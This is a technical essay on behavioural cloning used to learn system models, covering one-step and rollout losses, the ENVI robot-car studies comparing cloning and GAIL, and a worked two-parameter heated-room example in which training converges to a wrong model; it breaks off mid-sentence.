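# Behavioural cloning for learned system models: how it works, why its loss converges quickly, and how it fails when the data is incomplete

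## Fitting a model to a system's recorded inputs and outputs

Behavioural cloning trains a model to copy a process's behaviour from a log of its inputs and outputs. A training program adjusts the model until it gives the recorded output for each recorded input. This is supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer. Most work on behavioural cloning copies whatever operates a machine, such as a driver, a pilot or a control program, but the same method can copy the machine itself. The result, called a system model, predicts the machine's next condition from its current condition and an action. Engineers use such models to test or train control programs without running the real machine.

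### States, actions and transitions

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. For a heated room, the indoor temperature is enough for now. An *action* is an input applied to the system from outside, here the power of an electric heater. The *controller* chooses the actions, and may be a thermostat, a person at the switch or an AI agent. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, a controller is usually called a *policy*.

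The *transition function* gives the state that follows from a given state and action. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) writes it as $T: S \times A \to S$, where $S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ the set of possible actions. If the outcome is partly random, the function gives a probability for each possible next state. A recorded *trajectory* lists the states and actions in the order they occurred.

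These definitions assume that the current state and action determine what comes next, so earlier history adds no information. A state that contains only air temperature does not meet this assumption. Warm walls keep giving off heat after the heater stops, so two rooms at 19 °C can cool at different rates. The usual remedy is to add either the wall temperature, measured by a sensor, or the last several readings as a stand-in for it.

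Here is an hour from an invented log, with a reading every ten minutes.

| Time | Indoor temperature (°C) | Heater power (kW) | Temperature ten minutes later (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 18.0 | 2 | 18.6 |
| 08:10 | 18.6 | 2 | 19.2 |
| 08:20 | 19.2 | 2 | 19.8 |
| 08:30 | 19.8 | 0 | 19.5 |
| 08:40 | 19.5 | 0 | 19.2 |
| 08:50 | 19.2 | 0 | 18.9 |

Each row is one training example for a model of the room. The input is the temperature and the heater power, and the output is the temperature ten minutes later. Once the log is split this way, the training program ignores the order of the rows. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, describes the same step for records of human operators and calls it debatable, because an operator's choices almost always depend on what has just happened as well as on the present state. The same is true of the thermostat in the table,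 which switches its heater at one temperature on the way up and at another on the way down. At 19.2 °C the heater is on at 08:20 and off at 08:50, so no function of the current temperature alone can reproduce the thermostat's behaviour.

The training pairs must also account for any delay between an input and the output it causes. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) used logs of people flying a simulated aircraft and paired each control movement with the aircraft's state some time earlier, because a pilot takes a second or more to react. An oil-filled radiator causes the same problem for the room, because much of its heat arrives after the first reading taken once it is switched on.

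### The two usual losses

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the recorded ones; training lowers it by adjusting the model's parameters, written together as $\theta$. For quantities such as temperature the common choice is the squared error. If $f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ is the model's prediction from state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, and the log holds $N$ examples, the loss is

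$$L_{\text{sq}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert s_{t+1} - f_\theta(s_t, a_t)\rVert^2 .$$

A model that predicts 18.4 °C for the first row of the table misses by 0.2, and the row adds 0.04 to the sum.

Some models give a probability for every possible next state, $p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. For these the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood:

$$L_{\text{nll}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) .$$

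If the model gave an outcome a probability of 0.8, that outcome adds about 0.22 to this sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The formula also suits outputs that are not numbers, such as whether a door is open or which word comes next in a text.

The same parameters minimise both losses if the predicted distribution is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the model's prediction (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*). The losses lead to different predictions when the same input can produce quite different outcomes. Suppose somebody opens the window on half of all mornings and this is not recorded in the log. The squared error is smallest at the average of the two resulting temperatures, which may hardly ever occur, whereas a model with a flexible distribution can put half its probability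 on each.

Either formula, computed with the true recorded state as input, gives the *one-step loss*.

### From copying the controller to copying the system

The phrase "behavioural cloning" comes from attempts to capture human skill. Researchers made these attempts because skilled operators of cranes or aircraft can show what they do but cannot describe it fully enough for anyone to program it. Bratko credits the phrase to a 1993 publication by Donald Michie, but the practice is older. Osa and colleagues list work by Widrow and Smith in 1964 and by Chambers and Michie in 1969.

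Most accounts give ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) as the early example. It was a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the 1988 version, described in *ALVINN*, on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. Surveys often describe this version, not quite correctly, as a copy of recorded human steering. A follow-up, described in his *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned from a human driver, with the latest camera image as the input and the driver's chosen steering direction as the target.

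He had already seen that such data contains no examples of returning to the middle of the road, because a good driver stays there. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make fourteen extra views in which the van appeared to be elsewhere on the road, and corrected the steering direction for each.

In all this work the model imitates the controller, which takes a state and returns an action, $s_t \to a_t$. A model can also imitate the system, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, $(s_t, a_t) \to s_{t+1}$. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) treats the transition function as a "dual agent" that a model can imitate by the same method it would use to imitate a driver. The table above can train a copy of the thermostat, with the temperature as input and the heater power as output, or a copy of the room,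 with both of those as input and the last column as output. *Environment Imitation* (2022) applies this idea to the environments of software-controlled machines, so that engineers can check the software against a learned model of its environment.

Researchers studying human skill had come close to this idea earlier. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko found that controllers copied directly from operators were often brittle. They split the task into learning the operator's trajectories and learning the system's dynamics, but their goal was still a controller. The same is true of what Osa and colleagues call "model-based" behavioural cloning, which uses a system model to help copy an operator.

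Exchanging the roles does change the effect of a mistake. A copied thermostat acts on a real room, which still responds as a real room however badly the copy behaves, whereas a copied room may respond wrongly. Users of a copied room also usually want to try a controller other than the one that produced the log, and a program that searches for the best controller will tend to choose one that looks good because of the model's errors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this exploitation of model errors as a particular danger of planning with a learned model.

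Control engineers had been fitting models to recorded inputs and outputs for decades, under the name *system identification*. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, date the work on linear systems to the late 1950s. In their account, the method requires data, a set of candidate models and a way to choose among them, and the chosen model is then validated on further data that cover its intended use. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues describes the reinforcement-learning version (collect transitions, fit a next-state model by squared error, plan with it) and notes in a footnote that this is essentially system identification. The name "behavioural cloning" is useful mainly because it connects the problem to research on copied controllers, especially on how their errors build up.

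### One-step predictions and rollouts

A fitted model has two quite different uses. It can predict one step ahead from measured data: the thermometer reads 19.2 °C, the heater is on, and the model gives the temperature in ten minutes. When the ten minutes are up, a new measurement replaces the prediction, and any error goes no further. Or it can run a *rollout*, a simulation that starts from one true state and then feeds each prediction back in as the next input:

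$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(\hat{s}_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{s}_0 = s_0 .$$

The hat marks a predicted state. The rollout's *horizon* is its number of steps. For the heated room, one day at ten minutes a step gives a horizon of 144. The actions may come from a fixed schedule or from a controller that responds to the simulated temperatures.

Schoukens and Ljung call the two uses prediction and simulation, and consider a good nonlinear simulation model much harder to get. A model can have a low one-step loss without capturing how the system responds to its inputs. For example, a model of the room that always predicts no change in temperature is off by 0.3 to 0.6 °C per row of the table. With a reading every ten seconds, it would be off by only around a hundredth of a degree, although it ignores the heater. In a rollout from 18.0 °C, it predicts 18.0 °C at every step. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear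 System Identification* (2019) explains that each one-step prediction starts from measured data, which makes the model's own characteristics hard to see. Anyone who wants a simulator therefore has to test the model on rollouts.

### Gaps, bias, shift and accumulating error

*Coverage* is the share of the inputs met in use that are represented in the training data. A log recorded in winter, when the room stayed between 18 and 20 °C, has no examples of the room at 28 °C in July. Such gaps matter less if the system really follows a straight-line relation, because a few points then determine it everywhere. For a curved relation, Schoukens and Ljung warn that the data give no information about its shape outside the sampled region, where the model has to rely on physical knowledge.

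*Biased data* are records collected in a way that makes the fitted relation differ from the system's true response. Suppose the log leaves out the outdoor temperature. The thermostat runs the heater hardest on the coldest days, when the room also loses heat fastest, so the log pairs high power with weak warming. A model fitted to these records will understate the heater's effect. Ten more years of data collected under the same thermostat would repeat this pattern, so the error would remain. Recording the outdoor temperature or setting the heater at random for a while would help correct it.

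*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in the training data and the inputs in use. In the room example, it occurs when somebody uses the model to test a new controller that saves energy by letting the temperature fall to 12 °C overnight. The old thermostat never let the room get that cold, so the model has to extrapolate for most of the night.

A rollout can itself produce a shift. If one prediction is 0.3 °C too warm, the next starts from the wrong temperature, and a simulated thermostat may switch off a step early, making the action wrong too. *Compounding error* is this growth of error along a rollout as each mistake changes the inputs to later predictions. Xu and colleagues describe the same mechanism in copied controllers, where a small error leads to a state missing from the records and the next error is likely to be larger. How quickly errors grow depends on the system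 as well as the model. Heat loss to the outside tends to shrink an error in a room's temperature, while an error in the position of a pendulum balanced upright tends to grow.

Behavioural cloning scores each step separately. An alternative, *adversarial imitation*, scores what the model produces when it runs. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the model's rollouts from real records, while the model learns to produce rollouts that the discriminator can't distinguish from them. For the room, the discriminator would detect a run of simulated temperatures that drifted steadily upwards, even if every step looked plausible. The best-known form is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon devised for copying controllers. It can be applied to systems through the same exchange of roles.

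## A robot car's surroundings, cloned from a few seconds of driving

ENVI, short for "environment imitation", is the method mentioned above for testing control software against a learned model of its surroundings. Shin, Shin and Bae tried it on a LEGO robot car, first in the 2022 preprint *Environment Imitation* and then in a larger 2024 study, *Virtual Environment Model Generation for CPS Goal Verification using Imitation Learning*. "CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical parts.

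An engineer who has written a lane-keeping program wants to know how far the car will stray from its lane. Tyre grip and sensor readings vary between drives, so one drive isn't enough to tell, and hundreds of drives take time and money. A physics simulator could replace most of them, but it requires an accurate description of the wheels, motors and road, while a learned model needs only recorded drives. In ENVI, the lane-keeping program is the controller, and everything that determines the next sensor reading is the system.

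### A log of brightness and steering

The road is a strip of paper, white on one side and black on the other, and the car has to follow the border between them. A sensor facing the floor measures brightness from 0 (darkest) to 100 (brightest), and a reading of 50 means the car is on the border. The recorded state consists only of this number, and the action is a steering angle.

The 2022 controller turns right by a fixed angle when brightness is above 50, turns left by the same angle when it is below 50, and goes straight when it is exactly 50. The researchers made five versions, with angles of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees. They recorded 30 one-second logs for each version, and each log holds 25 pairs of brightness and steering angle.

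Brightness shows where the car is but not which way it is pointing. Two cars with the same reading may be heading towards the border or away from it, so they will have different readings a moment later. ENVI deals with this by using recent history, the same remedy as for the warm walls of the heated room. The model's input is the last ten pairs, which cover 0.4 seconds, and its output is the next brightness reading. If $s$ is brightness and $a$ is the steering angle, example number $j$ is

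$$x_j = \langle (s_j, a_j), \ldots, (s_{j+9}, a_{j+9}) \rangle, \qquad y_j = s_{j+10} .$$

This window of ten pairs slides along the log one step at a time. In the first example, the model predicts reading 10 from pairs 0 to 9. In the second, it predicts reading 11 from pairs 1 to 10. A log of 25 pairs gives 15 examples, so three such logs give 45 and thirty give 450.

The model is a neural network that takes 20 numbers (ten readings and ten angles, scaled to between −1 and 1), passes them through layers of 256 units and returns one number. It has more than 70,000 adjustable weights, so it could easily memorise 45 examples.

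### The cloning algorithm

Training starts from random weights. The examples stay grouped by log, with $X$ for the windows from one log and $Y$ for the readings that followed them. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on every window in $X$ to get the predicted readings $Y'$.
2. Compute the loss from the differences between $Y'$ and $Y$.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, using a standard optimiser called Adam.
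4. Move to the next log. After the last one, start another pass, unless the stopping condition holds.

The 2022 experiments stopped after 300 passes. Every window in step 1 comes from the log, so the loss is the one-step loss. The algorithm uses the controller's recorded actions but never runs the controller.

As written, it makes one adjustment per log in each pass. Three logs therefore give 900 adjustments and thirty give 9,000, so a model with more data also gets more training.

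To use the finished model, the engineer supplies ten real pairs from the start of a drive. The model predicts the next brightness, and the controller chooses a steering angle in response. This new pair replaces the oldest pair in the window. Shin's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Environment Model Generation Using Imitation Learning*, sets out this rollout as a loop. After ten steps, the model has predicted every reading in the window, and cloning never trains it on such windows.

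### Training against a discriminator

ENVI's adversarial algorithm, a version of GAIL, is meant to close that gap. It needs the same logs, a second network as the discriminator, and a working copy of the controller. For each log, it trains the discriminator and then the system model.

The discriminator takes 21 numbers, which make up a window and the reading that is supposed to follow it, and returns a score between 0 and 1. To provide training data for the discriminator, the system model predicts the next reading for every recorded window, as in cloning. The discriminator learns to give high scores to the recorded readings and low scores to the predicted ones.

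The system model then trains on a rollout. It starts from the first window in the log and predicts a reading, which the discriminator scores. The controller responds to the predicted reading, the window moves forward, and the loop continues for about the length of the log. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation uses the scores as rewards and adjusts the model's weights to raise them. It discounts rewards by only 1% per step, so a prediction that leads to implausible readings five steps later is penalised almost as much as one that looks wrong immediately.

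According to *Environment Imitation*, this method works with little data because it trains on simulated windows as well as recorded ones. But the simulated windows contain no new measurements, and the discriminator that scores them learned from the same few logs.

ENVI's published algorithm also differs from the usual form of GAIL. *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (Jena, Liu and Sycara, 2020) describes a version that trains the discriminator on the imitator's own rollouts. ENVI's discriminator trains only on recorded windows, then scores windows made partly or wholly of predictions. Distribution shift can therefore affect the discriminator too, and its scores may be least reliable where the model has drifted furthest from the records.

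Copying a system has one practical advantage over copying a controller. Jena and colleagues point out that GAIL normally needs very many interactions with the environment, which take computing time and, on a real robot, cause wear and safety problems. ENVI's rollouts need only the learned model and the controller's code.

### Combining the two

The third algorithm trains the discriminator in the same way but adjusts the system model with both losses, so the model learns from the recorded next readings and from the scores of its own rollouts. In Shin's account, the two losses are simply added.

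Ho and Ermon had suggested combining cloning with GAIL, and Jena and colleagues turned the suggestion into an algorithm for copying controllers. Theirs changes the balance as training proceeds:

$$L_t = \alpha_t L_{\text{clone}} + (1 - \alpha_t) L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_0^{\,t} .$$

Here $t$ counts training iterations and $\alpha_0$ is about 0.933, so the weight on cloning halves every ten iterations. Early in training, the discriminator's scores carry little information, and cloning helps the imitator learn quickly. Later, the cloning term can make the imitator overfit the few recorded examples. In tests with a single recorded trajectory, a larger fixed weight on cloning made learning faster but the final result worse. ENVI's plain sum keeps the weight on cloning constant, so it may not get the full benefit of combining cloning with the discriminator.

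Cloning first and then switching to GAIL, which seems simpler than blending them gradually, worked badly. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this sequence scored 14 points, compared with 1,776 for cloning alone, 3,036 for GAIL alone and 3,554 for the gradual blend. The expert that supplied the recordings scored 3,593. In a car-racing game played from images, cloning scored 695, GAIL 420, the sequence 595 and the blend 733. GAIL had trouble learning to interpret the images from the discriminator's noisy rewards, while cloning did well because most of the track requires little planning. Whether cloning or GAIL is better therefore depends on the task, but the blend beat each of them on both tasks.

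### Accuracy with 3 to 30 logs

The 2022 study judged each model by how well it reproduced the results of road tests. Eight measures describe a drive. Two of them are the number of periods the car spends close to the border and their total duration. The other six are the number, total size and total duration of its swings to one side, and the same three for the other side. The researchers recorded 100 further drives for each controller and ran 100 simulations, each beginning with the first ten pairs of one of those drives. They scaled every measure to between 0 and 1 and computed

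$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \left| m_i^{\text{real}} - m_i^{\text{sim}} \right| ,$$

where $m_i$ is the result for measure $i$. They repeated the experiment 30 times and reported averages.

For comparison, a model that changes the brightness at random, whatever the car does, scored 82.47% with the 30-degree controller. A score in the eighties is therefore very poor, and the differences that matter are in the last few points of the scale.

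The table gives accuracies in per cent. In the first column of results, the model trained and ran with the 30-degree controller only. In the other three, it trained on logs from the 10-, 30- and 50-degree controllers. The second column averages over those three controllers, and the last two are for controllers that supplied no training data.

| Method | Logs | 30° only | 10°, 30° and 50° | New: 20° | New: 40° |
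|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 82.47 | 77.54 | 79.63 | 81.60 |
| Cloning | 3 | 97.53 | 97.10 | 97.09 | 97.79 |
| Cloning | 15 | 97.27 | 97.30 | 96.62 | 98.18 |
| Cloning | 30 | 97.49 | 97.67 | 96.71 | 98.03 |
| GAIL | 3 | 96.15 | 96.68 | 97.03 | 96.85 |
| GAIL | 15 | 97.62 | 98.15 | 98.94 | 98.18 |
| GAIL | 30 | 97.83 | 98.63 | 99.21 | 98.73 |
| Combination | 3 | 98.69 | 98.23 | 98.44 | 98.76 |
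| Combination | 15 | 99.20 | 98.46 | 97.47 | 99.32 |
| Combination | 30 | 99.30 | 98.71 | 97.51 | 99.53 |

Cloning does well with three seconds of driving and hardly improves with more. For the single controller, cloning's accuracy stays at about 97.5% with ten times as much data (and ten times as many adjustments). More logs of the same controller on the same strip of paper probably add few new situations, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the remaining error. With the same increase in data and adjustments, the combination's error falls from 1.31 points to 0.70, and GAIL's falls from 3.85 to 2.17.

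*Environment Imitation* concludes that GAIL and the combination outperform cloning "in all cases" for new controllers, but the table contradicts this. With three logs, cloning beats GAIL by 0.06 points on the 20-degree controller and by 0.94 on the 40-degree one. With 15 logs, they tie at 98.18% on the 40-degree controller. The published tables give averages without a measure of spread, so the 0.06-point gap may be noise, but the other two results still contradict the claim.

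With three logs, cloning beats GAIL on both the 30-degree and the 50-degree controller, so a similar claim, that cloning never outperforms the other methods on the three training controllers, is also wrong. In these results GAIL is weakest with the least data and overtakes cloning only with more logs, yet the preprint attributes GAIL's better results to its ability to learn from little data.

The combination does better, with the highest accuracy at all three log counts for the single controller and for every new controller when there are only three logs. But its accuracy on the 20-degree controller falls by almost a point from 3 logs to 30, and GAIL is more accurate there with 30 logs.

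### Controllers that supplied no training data

Reusing the model for a new controller would save the most road testing, but it is also the harder test of whether the training data covers enough cases. In the 2022 experiment, the new angles, 20 and 40 degrees, lie between angles in the training data. For example, the network estimates the effect of a 20-degree turn after training on turns of 10 and 30 degrees. The experiment doesn't test it at 5 degrees, at 70 degrees, or on a different road. High accuracy here shows that the model can fill small gaps in its data, but is weak evidence of how it performs outside the range of that data.

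Shin's thesis tested this more thoroughly. For each of two driving systems, he took five controller settings, trained models on every possible selection of them, and tested each model on the settings left out. A model trained on logs from settings 2 and 4, for example, was tested inside its training range on setting 3 and outside it on settings 1 and 5. The simulations were significantly less accurate outside the range. Accuracy improved when the training logs covered more settings and when the nearest training setting was closer to the tested one. Shin concludes that a model is reusable within the range of its training controllers but may be less accurate beyond it.

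These three effects overlap. With only one training controller, every other controller counts as outside the range, so the tests outside the range include all those of models trained on the least varied data. That lack of variety may cause part of the loss of accuracy. Either way, the practical advice is to collect logs at the extremes of the range of controllers to be tested and at several points in between.

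Training on a single controller carries a further risk that testing with the same controller cannot reveal. The 30-degree controller always gives the same steering angle for the same brightness, so the angle adds no information beyond the brightness. A network could therefore ignore the steering, as the room model ignored the heater, and still get a low loss, then fail with a controller that steers differently. Logs from three controllers reduce this risk because they pair similar brightness readings with different angles.

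### Two driving systems, with errors in millimetres

The 2024 study replaced the percentage score with physical units and added a second driving system. In the first system, the car again follows the border on the paper, but the controller now sets a turning rate. In the second, adaptive cruise control, the car follows another robot and adjusts its speed to stay 200 mm behind it. The recorded state is the gap between them, measured by an ultrasonic sensor, and the action is the driving speed.

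Shin and colleagues built three versions of each controller and drove each version 50 times, for a total of 150 logs per system. A lane-keeping drive lasted about 5 seconds and a cruise-control drive about 10, with 20 readings a second. They split each version's 50 logs into five groups of ten and tested on each group in turn, using 20 of the other 40 logs to train the model and 20 to choose the best saved copy. The model does not improve steadily during adversarial training, so the 2024 algorithms save a copy after every pass in case the last one is not the best.

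They compared 18 configurations, made up of every combination of three choices:

- **Training algorithm:** cloning, GAIL or the two combined.
- **Output:** a single predicted reading, or a mean and a standard deviation from which the simulation draws a random reading.
- **Choice of copy:** the lowest one-step loss, or the closest match between whole rollouts and real drives by either of two distance measures. One compares the two series moment by moment, and the other (dynamic time warping) allows one series to run ahead of the other or behind it.

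To score a configuration, they measured safety and passenger comfort in each drive, then compared the distribution of results in simulation with the distribution on the road. The safety measure was the car's largest deviation from the lane centre or, for cruise control, how close it came to breaching the safe distance. The comfort measure was the largest jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

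The training algorithm made the largest difference in both systems. The combination with random output took the top three places in each. Random output clearly helped in lane keeping but made no significant difference on average in cruise control. The method of choosing the copy mattered least, and selecting by one-step loss worked about as well as selecting by whole rollouts.

For the errors in millimetres, the researchers used the combination with random output and chose the copy by dynamic time warping. The table shows the average difference between simulated and real safety results.

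| Model | Lane keeping (mm) | Cruise control (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.04 | 86.07 |
| Polynomial regression | 2.37 | 28.34 |
| Random forest | 1.66 | 18.77 |
| ENVI | 1.19 | 10.49 |

ENVI's errors in passenger comfort were also the lowest in both systems. The cruise-control error is about 5% of the 200 mm gap that the controller tries to keep, which Shin and colleagues consider acceptably small given the noise in the distance sensor. They also say they lack the expertise to set an acceptable limit, which would depend on the vehicle.

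Polynomial regression and random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) are also behavioural cloning, applied to the same windows and next readings with a different kind of model. The study describes them as alternatives to imitation learning, so the comparison is less informative about imitation learning than it appears. ENVI differs from them in its neural network, adversarial loss, random output and choice among saved copies, and the table cannot show how much each contributed.

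Random output alone could account for some of ENVI's advantage, because real drives varied while the two regression models gave nearly the same result each time a simulation was repeated. The researchers also chose ENVI's configuration using the same test logs they used to compare it with the baselines, which slightly favours ENVI. The fairest test of the adversarial loss compares configurations that have the same network and output type and differ only in the training algorithm. The combination scored better there too, but the study plots those scores without converting them to millimetres.

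In another experiment, which varied the amount of training data, ENVI scored about as well with one log as the regression models did with 20. This supports the claim that the full method needs few road tests, but it does not show that cloning alone would need so few.

### Speed of convergence and longer runs

Both ENVI papers state that the cloning loss converges quickly because cloning is supervised learning, and that GAIL converges slowly or sometimes fails to converge. Neither paper measures convergence or publishes loss curves or training times, and both trained cloning and GAIL for the same number of passes (300 in 2022 and 500 in 2024). Their explanation is sound within limits (the next section works through it on a system with two parameters), but their experiments do not test it.

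Jena and colleagues measured how quickly cloning converges, although for copied controllers rather than system models. They set the half-life in their formula to ten iterations, half the number of passes cloning took to converge, so convergence took about 20 passes. Their plots also show cloning levelling off below the best performance while GAIL continues to improve on most of the robot tasks.

The ENVI papers give compounding error as a main reason for going beyond cloning, but they offer little evidence of it on the LEGO car. The main 2022 simulations lasted at most 25 steps, or one second of driving. *Environment Imitation* reports that errors did not build up with any of the algorithms, including cloning, in runs ten times longer, but it gives no figures for those runs.

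Several features of the experiment could explain this. The controller turns back towards the border whenever the simulated brightness departs from 50, and such feedback can keep errors from growing. The brightness scale has fixed ends, which limits how wrong any prediction can be. The eight measures also record how often, how far and for how long the car swings, but not when, so a simulated car that swings left while the real one swings right could still get a perfect score. The result is therefore little evidence about systems that are unstable or lack a correcting controller.

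It also leaves partly unexplained why the combination did better. If cloning showed no build-up of error even in the long runs, the adversarial loss must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the size and timing of the swings more realistic.

All of this evidence comes from LEGO robots on short, simple tracks, and the researchers call for trials on more complex systems and a proper study of sensor noise. The more recent papers highlighted on Shin's homepage are on other subjects: a language for modelling workflows (2025) and checking time delays in black-box systems (2026).

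## A two-parameter system worked by hand: fast convergence to a wrong model

The ENVI papers claim that cloning converges quickly because it is supervised learning. A system with only two unknown parameters is small enough that we can check this claim by hand. It also shows how a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still be badly wrong.

The system is a simplified heated room. Let $s$ be the room's deviation from its target temperature in degrees, and let $u$ be the heater's deviation from its usual power in kilowatts. From one reading to the next, the room follows

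$$s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t + 0.5\,u_t + e_t ,$$

where $e_t$ is a random disturbance from draughts and sunshine, with an average of zero and no link to earlier disturbances. Without extra heating, 90% of a deviation remains after one step. Each extra kilowatt adds half a degree. The model has the right form, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = a s_t + b u_t$, so the correct answer is $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$.

During logging, the controller applied $u_t = -0.8 s_t$, which lowers the power when the room is too warm. Putting this into the equation gives $s_{t+1} = 0.5 s_t + e_t$. A disturbance variance of 0.75 then keeps the variance of $s$ at 1, because a quarter of the variance carries over at each step and the disturbance supplies the rest.

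### Why the one-step loss falls quickly

The input and target for each row of the log are recorded, so they stay fixed as the model changes. A computer can therefore calculate the errors for all rows at once. Training needs no rollout, where each prediction depends on the last, and a mistake on one row does not affect the others. A neural network has the same advantages.

A model that is linear in its parameters also has a convex squared-error loss, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, finds the minimum by setting the loss's derivatives to zero. For this model, that gives two linear equations in $a$ and $b$, which we can solve directly if the inputs vary enough.

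Larger models usually rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a short way downhill. Its speed depends on the input covariance $C$, the average of $x_t x_t^\top$ with $x_t = (s_t, u_t)$. The eigenvectors of $C$ are directions in the space of parameters, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the inputs vary along one of them. Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, a set of course notes on neural-network training, shows that the errors along different eigenvectors shrink independently. If $\delta_j$ is the initial error along direction $j$ and $\eta$ is the step size, then after $k$ steps

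$$\text{error}_j = (1 - \eta\lambda_j)^k\,\delta_j , \qquad \text{excess loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j\,(1 - \eta\lambda_j)^{2k}\,\delta_j^2 .$$

The excess loss is the loss minus its minimum. The factor of one half comes from defining the loss as half the mean squared error. Any step size below $2/\lambda_{\max}$ makes the excess loss fall exponentially. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

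The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ appears twice in the second formula, so a direction with a small $\lambda_j$ takes many steps to learn and adds little to the loss while it remains wrong. The early fall in the loss therefore comes almost entirely from directions in which the data vary a lot.

### Losses that are harder to minimise

A loss computed on rollouts loses most of these advantages. With the heater at its usual power, the model's prediction after $H$ steps is $a^H s_0$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $H a^{H-1} s_0$. Over 50 steps, the derivative's coefficient on $s_0$ is about 5,300 for $a = 1.1$ and less than a trillionth for $a = 0.5$, so no single step size suits both. The loss is also no longer bowl-shaped. A loss that scores only the second step of a rollout is proportional to $(0.81 - a^2)^2$, plus a constant, and has minima at 0.9 and −0.9. Its gradient is zero at $a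 = 0$, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* that engineers usually fit one-step models because of this computational difficulty. When they trained their own model on five-step rollouts, they started the optimiser from the one-step solution. They also prove that for a stable linear system with a fully measured state, the one-step fit gives the most accurate rollouts once the log is long enough. A multi-step loss accumulates the disturbances of several steps, which makes its estimates noisier. The proof assumes that the recorded actions were random, which is not true of the room's log.

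Another problem with adversarial training is that its target moves. Suppose the heater stays at its usual power, so only $a$ is unknown, and the discriminator scores a transition as $w\,s_t s_{t+1}$, where $w$ is its only weight. With the variance of $s$ at 1, the average gap between its scores for real and predicted transitions is $w(0.9 - a)$. The discriminator adjusts $w$ to widen the gap, and the model adjusts $a$ to narrow it. If $w$ and $a$ start at zero and are updated simultaneously with step size 0.1, $a$ passes 0.9 at step 16, reaches 1.95 at step 32 and then turns back. The swings keep growing. Gradient descent on the one-step loss with the same step size brings $a$ to 0.87 by step 32.

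GAIL itself is more complicated, but its training loss also tends to oscillate. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) model the training of a copied controller with differential equations. The desired outcome is that the copy matches the expert and the discriminator scores everything at one half. They prove that the copy can't settle there, although the discriminator can, because GAIL also rewards the copy for entropy (randomness in its choice of actions), which pushes it away from the expert's behaviour. The proof therefore holds even with unlimited data.

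Without the entropy reward, the desired outcome would be a resting point, but Luo and colleagues keep the reward because it aids exploration and limits overfitting. A resting point would not guarantee convergence anyway, because the one-weight example has one at $a = 0.9$ and $w = 0$, and training spirals away from it. Luo and colleagues add a term to the loss, which reduced the oscillation and sped up convergence on simulated robots. They prove that training then settles, but only for a simplified one-step version that starts close to the goal.

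### One log, infinitely many models

The one-step loss has none of these troubles, so training on the room's log is quick and stable. In every row, however, $u$ equals $-0.8s$, and the model's prediction reduces to $(a - 0.8b)\,s$. Any pair with

$$a - 0.8\,b = 0.5$$

therefore fits the log as well as the true pair does. One such pair is $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$, a room in which the heater does nothing.

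The starting point determines which pair $(a, b)$ training finds, because every row changes the parameters by a multiple of $(1, -0.8)$. Descent stops when $a - 0.8b$ reaches 0.5. From zero, it ends at $a = 0.305$ and $b = -0.244$. From $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, it ends at $a = 0.793$ and $b = 0.366$, with exactly the same loss. In Grosse's general result, directions in which the data do not vary have an eigenvalue of zero. The parameters never move along these directions, so descent ends at the minimum closest to its start.

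The model trained from zero has the wrong sign for $b$, so turning up the heater cools its simulated room. In the log, high heater settings are followed by low temperatures, because the heater runs hard when the room is cold and a cold room tends to still be cold at the next reading.

Testing on new data from the same controller would not reveal the mistake. No model would have a lower one-step error. The model's rollouts would also be right, because under $u = -0.8s$ the simulated deviation halves at each step, as the real one does on average.

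Now suppose someone wires the controller backwards, so that it applies $u = +0.4s$. Apart from disturbances, the real deviation grows by a factor of $0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.1$ per step, so one degree becomes 2.6 degrees after ten steps. The model multiplies the deviation by $0.305 - 0.244 \times 0.4 = 0.21$ per step and predicts that one degree will shrink to less than a hundredth of a degree in three steps. An engineer who relied on this simulation would approve a controller that makes the room's temperature deviation grow.

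### A little exploration

Suppose the original controller also adds or subtracts 0.1 kW at random at every step. This exploratory noise has a variance of 0.01. With the variance of $s$ still at 1 (which now takes a disturbance variance of 0.7475), the input covariance is

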